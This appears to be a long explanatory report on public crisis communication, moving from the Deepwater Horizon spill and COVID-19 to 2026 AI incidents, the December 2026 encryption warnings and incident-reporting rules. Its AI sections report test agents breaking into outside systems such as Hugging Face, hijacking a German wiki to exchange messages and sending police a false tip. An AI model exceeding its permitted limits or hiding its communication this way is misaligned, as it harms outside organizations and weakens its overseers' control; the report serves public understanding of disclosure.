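| June 15 | Flow Rate Technical Group and two cabinet secretaries | 35,000 to 60,000 |
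| August 2 | Government scientists | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The May 13 row assumes that half the flow was oil, as experts then believed. The outside scientists had less access than the government but often used better methods. On May 12, BP released a 30-second video of the leak, and within a day the three scientists produced much higher estimates. One of them, Steven Wereley of Purdue University, calculated the plume's speed with software that tracks shapes in it from frame to frame. BP responded that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress's inquiry into the flow rate.

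In late April, officials estimated the flow at 5,000 barrels a day, about a twelfth of the true rate according to the government's final figures. Those figures imply that the well released 4.9 million barrels in total. In 2015 a federal judge settled on 4.0 million, which averages about nine times the officials' daily estimate.

### What the public did not hear

Officials insisted that the low estimates had not slowed the response, because they had planned for the worst case. The commission's staff was still checking this claim, but found that responders did have much higher figures. On April 23, the Coast Guard and NOAA received a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. Officials told the public that they were preparing for the worst case but did not give a number.

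The commission's staff were told that NOAA wanted to publish some of its worst-case models in late April or early May 2010, but the White House Office of Management and Budget refused. PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010) reported that the White House had blocked federal scientists. The staff paper, which relies on interviews with unnamed officials, is less definite about who decided to withhold the figures. In 2020, the same office held up the CDC's reopening guide.

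Even the Flow Rate Technical Group, which the government set up to correct the early estimates, left out important information. The range it published on May 27 combined the experts' minimum estimates, and its top was less than half the true flow. Some experts had also produced maximums above 50,000 barrels, but the group didn't publish them because it considered them unreliable. That was a good reason to be cautious, but the group could have published the maximums and said it distrusted them. It also withheld appendices that revealed disagreements among its experts.

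In August, by contrast, officials sounded too confident in public. On the morning of August 4, White House adviser Carol Browner said on television that more than three-quarters of the oil was gone. At a briefing that afternoon, NOAA's head, Jane Lubchenco, said at least half was gone. Both were describing the same report, which scientists had based on a tool for directing the cleanup. Browner's figure included oil that had dissolved or broken into tiny droplets and could still be in the water. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2012) later concluded that just over 2 million barrels had remained in the deep sea.

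The commission's staff thought the low estimates made the government look either incompetent or less than candid, and undermined public confidence. That is plausible, but the staff didn't cite surveys that measured the loss. The evidence for the final estimate is stronger, because several groups reached similar figures by different methods. A team led by NOAA used only chemical measurements and came to nearly the same answer as the scientists who used video and pressure readings.

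### Why coordination did not prevent conflict over COVID-19

The US had many coordinating bodies during the pandemic. The health department led the federal response until mid-March 2020, when the President put FEMA in charge of running it, under the White House Task Force. FEMA's coordination center brought officials from several departments together, and the agency ran a web page to correct rumors. Many states and counties opened their own joint information centers. In January 2021, President Biden replaced the Task Force with a White House response team.

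A joint information center depends on a commander who can approve a message for everyone, and no one had that authority during the pandemic. Each governor ran a separate response. The US government had no authority over the WHO or the American Academy of Pediatrics. The Vice President's office cleared federal statements in 2020, so the approval process could not correct contradictions that came from the White House.

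The centers coordinate statements, not the policies behind them. When Georgia's governor and Atlanta's mayor disagreed about requiring masks, clearer statements could have made their dispute easier to follow but could not have ended it.

In some cases, officials could have used the system but apparently didn't. FEMA describes conference lines for briefing federal agencies, state officials and companies that run critical infrastructure. Calls on those lines a day before the CDC's May 2021 mask announcement would have reached many of the officials and companies the announcement surprised, though the news would probably have leaked.

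The system also needs trained people. House Democrats wrote in a May 2026 letter that FEMA had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its top 38 leadership positions were vacant, according to CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026). Bob Fenton, the acting administrator, told CBS that slightly more than 30 percent of the disaster workforce was available, which he considered normal. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many experienced information officers it has left.

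### The case for one voice and the case against it

The best argument for one official voice is that people in danger act on whatever information reaches them. In 2000, many people in Florida and Georgia fled a hurricane because of what they saw on The Weather Channel, before officials had decided what to advise. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, laboratories in Denver couldn't rule out anthrax in a sick postal worker, and postal workers in another city went to a clinic for antibiotics they didn't need. The CDC uses both cases to argue for early official information. A single message is especially useful in an evacuation, because people who receive different instructions can block each other's way. The experiments on conflicting advice also suggest that it lowers trust.

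The Deepwater Horizon response shows the main dangers of speaking with one voice. Giving a single number hid how uncertain the estimate was, and an office with no expertise in oil spills reportedly stopped scientists from publishing a higher estimate. Because the government had only one official figure, the mistake damaged the credibility of the whole response. Outside scientists exposed the error because they weren't part of the system and BP had released some of the data.

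These arguments are easier to reconcile if officials treat instructions and evidence differently. Gulf residents needed consistent advice on whether beaches and seafood were safe, but they did not need every scientist to agree on the flow rate. The commission's staff suggested publishing the data and methods behind estimates, along with the scenario responders were planning for. Agencies could do this and still give the public one set of instructions.

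But officials can also agree on the wrong instruction, as the WHO and the CDC did about masks until April 2020. A joint information center would have helped them give that advice more consistently. The main official evidence that another answer was possible came from governments that had ignored the advice.

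## AI incidents in 2026: who told the public, and when

In the summer and fall of 2026, several companies that train advanced AI models admitted that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. These were AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Most involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by their agents between July and October, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company executive. The executive's own count is over 80.

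The developers, the organizations their models had broken into, and the overseers (public bodies that supervise AI systems or respond to their failures) each decided when to speak and what to say. After a train derailment, an incident commander can approve a statement for everyone involved, but nobody could do that in these incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into some of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. The company had found no tampering with the models the public downloads, but it advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement. The response was close to what the CDC's crisis manual recommends, since the company released what it knew within days and admitted that it didn't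 know which AI model the attacker had used. It suggested the model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one with none.

Both were wrong. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for this, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. Until the announcement, readers had good reason to suspect a criminal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though The Record noted it wasn't clear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

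OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But in August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not realized the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's notice. Both accounts could be true if the team had noticed something odd on OpenAI's own network without connecting it to Hugging Face. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI did not withhold the news for five days, but it claimed more credit for the discovery than it deserved.

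OpenAI called its findings preliminary, which gave readers some warning that the account would change. Other AI executives pressed it for details, and on July 24 it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). On July 28 it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time. In late August, OpenAI published its own report, and METR, an outside research organization, published one that found about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

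In these updates, OpenAI changed its own account, as the CDC changed its isolation advice in December 2021. OpenAI handled the change better because it dated each update.

### What the EU's AI Office heard

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. On July 31, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

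OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office later judged both companies' documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) repeated this finding in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified it. The office responded to the documents by requesting information about security, outside testing and monitoring.

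That falls well short of a finding that either company broke the law. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had only asked for information, and that legal experts doubt the AI Act covers models a company is still testing. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The public had a news report of the AI Office's verdict but not the documents, so people couldn't judge whether OpenAI had told the office enough.

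The office also had gaps in its knowledge. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

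In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported this either. But a Commission spokesperson had already confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, though he would not say when it arrived. His statement is better evidence than Euractiv's sentence, which refers back to an earlier article.

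On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Four announcements of one failure

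A separate group of breaches happened during tests by Irregular, a security company that several developers paid to measure their models' hacking ability. A misunderstanding left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI's models had got past the barriers around their test.

Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into outside systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic had by then reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed, according to EDRM (2026). This supports the view of Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, quoted by Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*,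 that policy should encourage fast disclosure above all. Laseter worries that companies will hide problems if reporting them brings automatic punishment.

| Date (2026) | Who spoke | Audience | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27 | Anthropic | Irregular and the affected companies it could reach | Its models had broken into outside systems |
| Late July | Irregular | The developers concerned | Their models had breached outside systems in its tests |
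| July 30 | Anthropic | Public | Three incidents |
| By August 7 | Meta and OpenAI | Public | Their models had compromised outside organizations while Irregular was testing them |
| September 18 | Google | Press | Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May |
| By September 19 | Irregular | Press | All four developers' breaches were part of one issue |

The first two rows differ on who told whom. Anthropic said it had notified Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while Irregular said it had told the developers. Both could be right if Anthropic alerted Irregular, which then contacted its other clients.

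The four public disclosures came over seven weeks. Google spoke publicly only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The press had linked the first three developers to Irregular by early August, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that for months the coverage described separate breakouts by different models at different companies. Readers could easily infer that four developers had each lost control of a model, but the main cause was one badly configured test.

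A calculation like the earlier one for masks shows how much it matters whether breakouts share a cause. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that developers can contain their models, and that a reported breakout is twice as likely if they can't. Four unrelated breakouts would make the reader 94 percent confident that developers can't contain their models. If one faulty setup caused all four, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the reader should be only 67 percent confident.

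Readers could also overcorrect and take the incidents too lightly. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed test environment. This explanation suited everyone involved because it moved attention from the models to a setting that Irregular had already fixed. But the models did attack real companies. Meta's model was supposed to hack a fictitious company and broke into a real one whose website had the same name. The explanation also doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident.

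The 2026 announcements didn't contradict each other, so none of the four kinds of conflict from the pandemic fits them. The closest parallel is Brett Giroir's claim that the doctors had all signed off on the August 2020 testing guidance, which made one compromise look like several opinions. In 2026, people mistook one failure for several. Irregular was in the best position to correct them, since it had told all four developers about it by the end of July.

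### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach, according to the TechRadar article. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had known about the breach for a month by then, and that it sent the notice to a general inbox for the public. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It had shared preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack within days, but Hugging Face had already announced that attack.

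On July 18, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed 72 days later, in late September, and told the police in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

The two delays were similar in length but had different causes. If OpenAI had told Australia on the day it found out, the delay would have dropped from 84 days to about 54. If Anthropic had done the same for Philadelphia, the delay would have been less than two weeks shorter, because Anthropic was unaware of what its model had done for most of that time. Faster reporting would help in cases like Australia's, but cases like Philadelphia's need better monitoring. Long delays can also lead to lost evidence. According to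 the TechRadar article, computer logs are typically kept for 90 days, so Australia heard about the breach less than a week before the logs would typically have been deleted.

For weeks nobody said anything about these incidents that another body could contradict, so they aren't conflicts either. The pandemic's closest equivalent is the spring of 2020, when the CDC went about three months without a telephone briefing for reporters. But the public could see that the CDC had gone quiet, whereas in the AI cases Australians and Philadelphians didn't know there was anything to ask about.

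### "Must" and "voluntary" in Washington

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and gave the group 120 days to make recommendations.

Within days the Force had to respond to an incident. An Anthropic model meant to practice on a copy of a visa form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic had reported the episode itself. The Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, calling this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Force named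 no penalty and no way of checking compliance.

About a week later, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect classified ones, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. The practices, which are voluntary, include notifying outsiders affected by an incident and sharing information with the three agencies. On October 17 Clayton said on television that the government was requiring developers to address any harms, but according to MeriTalk, the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

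Within about eight days, federal bodies gave three answers to whether a developer had to report an incident: yes, no and perhaps later. These answers conflicted in the strict sense, much like the WHO's and the CDC's advice on masks. But the Force and the agencies all answer to the President, who could have settled the matter.

Part of the disagreement came from the two documents' scope. The Force's statement covered incidents of any kind, including jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into misbehaving. The agencies' main definition covers only agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and so defeat their operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A developer whose model had been jailbroken would therefore find its case only in the Force's statement.

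The agencies were closer to the truth about the law. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, although a few states set deadlines for a narrow class of incidents. Without such a law, the Force's "must" was a recommendation worded as an order, like Trump's claim in April 2020 that he had total power over stay-at-home orders. It may still have had some effect, since developers have good reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. The Force had until about February 1, 2027, to recommend binding rules, so it was still unsettled whether reporting would become mandatory when the encryption warnings came in December 2026.

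### The Commission's own delay

The European Commission expects developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it took four weeks to tell the public about an attack on its own systems. It detected the attack on October 22 and confirmed it internally on October 26. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), a spokesperson acknowledged it on November 19, a few hours after Politico had reported it. He said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. The EU's cybersecurity service had warned about ARTEX two weeks earlier and said it had seen similar activity against EU bodies.

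Comparing the Commission with developers is a little unfair, because outsiders attacked it on purpose, and an organization that is still removing an intruder has reason to keep quiet. But Hugging Face was in the same position in July, and it published its notice the week it detected the attack, while its investigation was unfinished and the attacker unknown.

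## The December 2026 encryption warnings: two official statements on one AI advance

On December 2, 2026, the NSA issued two statements about encryption weaknesses that AI companies had privately reported to the government. In its own press release, it called the discoveries part of a "significant threat". In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, it wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Unlike the summer's breaches, this was a capability jump, meaning a sudden and publicly important gain in what AI systems can do. No model had attacked anyone, and officials had to describe a possible future danger without helping anyone exploit it.

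### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a phone connects to a bank, the two must agree on a key over a connection that others may be monitoring. They usually do this with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on math problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum particles, could solve them, but nobody has built one.

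Post-quantum cryptography relies on other math problems, which should be too hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Organizations have reason to switch before quantum computers can break current encryption, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

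### The rumors and Anthropic's papers

On November 16, Anthropic privately shared new results on lattices with several outside cryptographers. On November 27, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers. People took the link as a hint that AI had broken something important. Weis replied that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

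Anthropic published four papers on Monday night, November 30. In the main one, unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of math behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the advance is "asymptotic", which means that it pays off only as the problem gets very large. The cost of the new attack grows roughly like this:

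cost = n^(c × log n)

Here n is the size of each block in the lattice and c is a constant. Earlier attacks take roughly 2^(d × n) steps, where d is another constant, and that number grows much faster. The table uses invented constants (c = 32, d = 0.5, with logarithms in base 2) to show how a method that is better in theory can be useless in practice.

| Block size n | Earlier attack, number of steps | New attack, number of steps |
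|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^2,048 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^4,608 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^6,272 |

The new attack performs best only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so they never reach that size. CIRG estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. It expected the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether an improved version could threaten real systems. Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the two standards use. CIRG recommended continuing the switch to the two standards because quantum computers could break the older algorithms with far fewer resources.

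Readers got the evidence and an outside assessment on the same day, which did not happen with the CDC's mask advice in May or July 2021. But rumors had already been circulating for days. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure owners of cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint is fair because, although Aaronson had already reassured readers that deployed systems were safe, Anthropic could have confirmed this over the weekend without publishing the papers early.

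### What each body told the public

Two days later the government gave people a new reason to worry. The table covers the main statements.

| Date | Who spoke | Audience | How they described the danger | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | NSA | Operators and suppliers of military, intelligence and classified systems | "Significant threat", together with quantum computing | "Immediately accelerate" the switch |
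| December 2 | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Industry and the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade "expeditiously" |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies | Organizations in general | Not described | Adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible |
| December 2 | Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive | Public, on X | "A big deal" | Treat the switch as urgent |
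| December 2 | UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK organizations | A further reason to switch | Speed up if data or systems are sensitive; otherwise take a "measured approach" |
| December 3 | NIST | Organizations in general | Confident in the new standards, reassessing the old ones | Aggressively accelerate planned switches |

The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They published their statement late at night, and some versions also listed SpaceX, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). Prince wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed but couldn't "give you all the details yet".

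Reuters reporters could not reconcile the joint statement with the NSA's release or Prince's warning, and the White House, CISA and the NSA did not answer their questions. On December 3, Futurism ran the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, which the NSA had not claimed. The same day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In the specialist press, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) appears to misattribute the NSA's "significant threat" sentence to the joint statement.

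In August 2023, CISA, NIST and the NSA jointly warned about the same long-term danger in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (NSA, 2023). In 2026, NIST issued its statement a day after the others. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST posted it late on December 3 without linking to it from its home page or news pages. NIST wrote that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. It apparently didn't address the private discoveries that had prompted the warnings.

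### Were the statements answering different questions?

Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, defended the government in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. He argued that the two statements were "answering different questions". The joint statement addressed whether attackers could break encryption widely today, while the NSA's was about data that spies are already collecting to decrypt later.

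A simple rule shows how both could be right. Data is at risk if:

years needed to upgrade + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break the encryption

If an attack becomes practical in ten years, an intelligence agency that needs four years to upgrade and must protect its secrets for 25 is already at risk, because those periods add up to 29 years. A shop that can upgrade in one year and must protect its customers' card details for three has six years to spare. The same attack can therefore be a significant threat to the agency without being an immediate threat to most of the public.

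The wording also supports Povolny. "Significant" doesn't mean "immediate" or "widespread". The NSA's sentence also combined the AI discoveries with existing concerns about quantum computing. The NSA wrote its release for operators of national security systems, who must protect some secrets for decades. The pandemic had similar cases, such as the advice that newly vaccinated people should keep wearing masks. The recommendations didn't conflict either. A bank that followed any of the US statements would have started replacing its encryption faster.

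But the audiences overlapped more than the defense suggests. The NSA also wrote in its release that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography, so an ordinary reader could reasonably feel included. The joint statement covered banks, hospitals and energy companies, and the eight companies did not distinguish between organizations with long-lived secrets and everyone else.

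The NCSC addressed both audiences in one short statement. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organizations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up, and told most others to improve their general security and take their time. The US agencies could have added a similar sentence to both of their statements. Instead, Povolny, who worked for a private company, had to explain the apparent contradiction after reporters noticed it.

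By this rule, if the new discoveries had made an attack practical within two years, the shop would have been at risk too, and the joint statement would have been wrong. The agencies said they had reached their assessment with the companies, but they published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

### What organizations were supposed to do

The NSA gave the most specific list of actions. It told operators to inventory the encryption they use, buy equipment with quantum-resistant protection, and design systems that can swap one algorithm for another, an ability called cryptographic agility. Some algorithms are built into hardware, so a bad purchase could require a costly replacement later. From January 1, new equipment for national security systems had to meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements, but the advice was only a recommendation for everyone else.

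Reports differed on the wider federal deadline. Otto reported that a presidential order had moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that agencies still had until 2035 to finish but had to protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption. The NCSC's existing timetable also gave large organizations until 2035, with a plan ready by 2028. None of the statements gave individuals much to do. People depend on companies to change the encryption that protects their phones and bank accounts, and can mainly help by installing updates.

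Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worried that panic would cause a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that programmers put into correcting how computers stored dates before the year 2000. He warned that a rushed switch could take important systems offline.

### What officials withheld

The government didn't name the affected algorithms or the companies that had made the discoveries. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the NSA also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public. An unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. If so, readers couldn't judge from the published papers how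 serious the threat was.

Several well-informed people offered their own answers, all of them unconfirmed as of December 4:

| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince | Organizations should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected | He said Cloudflare had been briefed |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library | There may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer | Inference from the algorithms in the NSA's guidance |
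| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken" | A source he called reliable |

The three claims support the same conclusion, but they may not be independent, since Schneier's source could have been repeating someone else's inference. Schneier also cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken if any attack on it is faster than the design should allow, even if the attack would take too much computing power for anyone to run.

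The NSA's guidance is weak evidence for Valsorda's theory. It told operators to remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but the NSA had none of those methods currently approved for national security systems, so the list may reflect existing rules. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, so it probably did not believe that someone had broken RSA at every size, though it may have believed that someone had broken smaller sizes.

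People in the cryptocurrency business, which relies on encryption to protect its money, guessed at what officials had left unexplained. The investor Nic Carter thought either that a lab had found a faster conventional attack on the math behind today's encryption or that the NSA was worried about the lattice result, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Other investors called for an immediate switch. Days earlier, a cryptocurrency executive had dismissed Anthropic's papers as a "nothingburger". Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, described the whole stock market as "up in arms" over the rumors, though this is an impression, not a measure of losses.

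Officials have good reason to keep some details secret. Naming a weak algorithm shows attackers where to look, and publishing the attack method could give them a working tool before anyone has upgraded. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after the repair, which often takes only weeks. Replacing an encryption algorithm across the internet takes years, so officials can't realistically keep the details secret until everyone has finished.

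The secrecy also meant that people had to take the NSA's word for it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian wrote that many cryptographers mistrust it. He raised the possibility that it had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them, but offered no evidence. He also understood that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, told people they were reading too much into the warnings, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. The NSA had already announced new post-quantum measures before the December warnings, which fits his view, but he couldn't show the public the discoveries either.

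The agencies could have answered some of these questions without revealing the technical details. Confirming that the private discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers would have disclosed little, because an official had already told a newspaper they were. The agencies could also have given a date for their next update, as the CDC's crisis manual advises when officials can't yet release everything. NIST promised a revised timetable for retiring older encryption "soon".

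## How developers and overseers could agree on public statements in advance

By December 2026, several laws gave AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents to governments, but nobody had agreed on how developers and overseers should inform the public. Software security, nuclear power and aviation have had working arrangements for this for decades, and AI developers and overseers could copy parts of them.

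### Whom developers have to tell

Reporting an incident usually means sending a formal notice to a government body, which is how NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) define it. Telling the public is a separate step that few rules require.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
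| California's SB 53 | State officials | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State officials | 72 hours | In force from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches under a voluntary code | In force |
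| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Investors, and so the public | Four business days after a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | In force for publicly traded companies |
| October 2026 federal practices | Affected parties, government and the public | As early as feasible for the public | Voluntary |

The state laws cover very little of what happened in 2026. All three use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers cases such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The EU's definition may not cover that breach either, although the Commission has said in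 nonbinding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

Even a short deadline helps only after a developer has noticed the problem. If the state laws had applied to the Medicare breach, a 15-day deadline would have cut OpenAI's 84-day delay to about 69 days, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut it to about 57.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. California will publish only an anonymized yearly summary of the reports it receives.

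The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 go further. According to The National Law Review, they recommend that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organizations it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. The last practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to give the public details, where appropriate, as early as feasible. "Where appropriate" leaves the decision to the developer. The practices also cover only incidents and near-misses, so they would not have applied to the encryption discoveries, in which no agent misbehaved.

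The Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. On November 12 he described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The accord that developers signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Several bills in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory, but none had become law.

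A GovAI brief recommends that mandatory reports cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These proposals would help governments and other developers learn from failures, but none of the brief's seven recommendations covers who should inform the public.

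The closest existing guide is *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), issued by CISA and the FBI with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises companies that provide computer services to set thresholds for speaking, and to choose a spokesperson and an approval path, before anything goes wrong. The guide is about outages, in which a company mostly speaks on its own behalf, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company and a government disagree.

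### Software flaws: a deadline that applies to everyone

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the software's maker privately. They agree on a publication date, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish. The flaw gets a public identification number, so people can tell whether two warnings concern the same problem. It often also gets a severity score from 0 to 10.

If the maker delays, the researcher publishes anyway. The CERT Coordination Center, a university group that mediates between researchers and makers, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but it withholds the technical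 details.

Fixed deadlines can cause harm. In January 2015 Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, and Microsoft accused Google of putting customers at risk. But using the same deadline for every maker removes much of the argument over timing, because the researcher chose it before anyone knew whose product had the flaw.

### Nuclear events: one scale for every country

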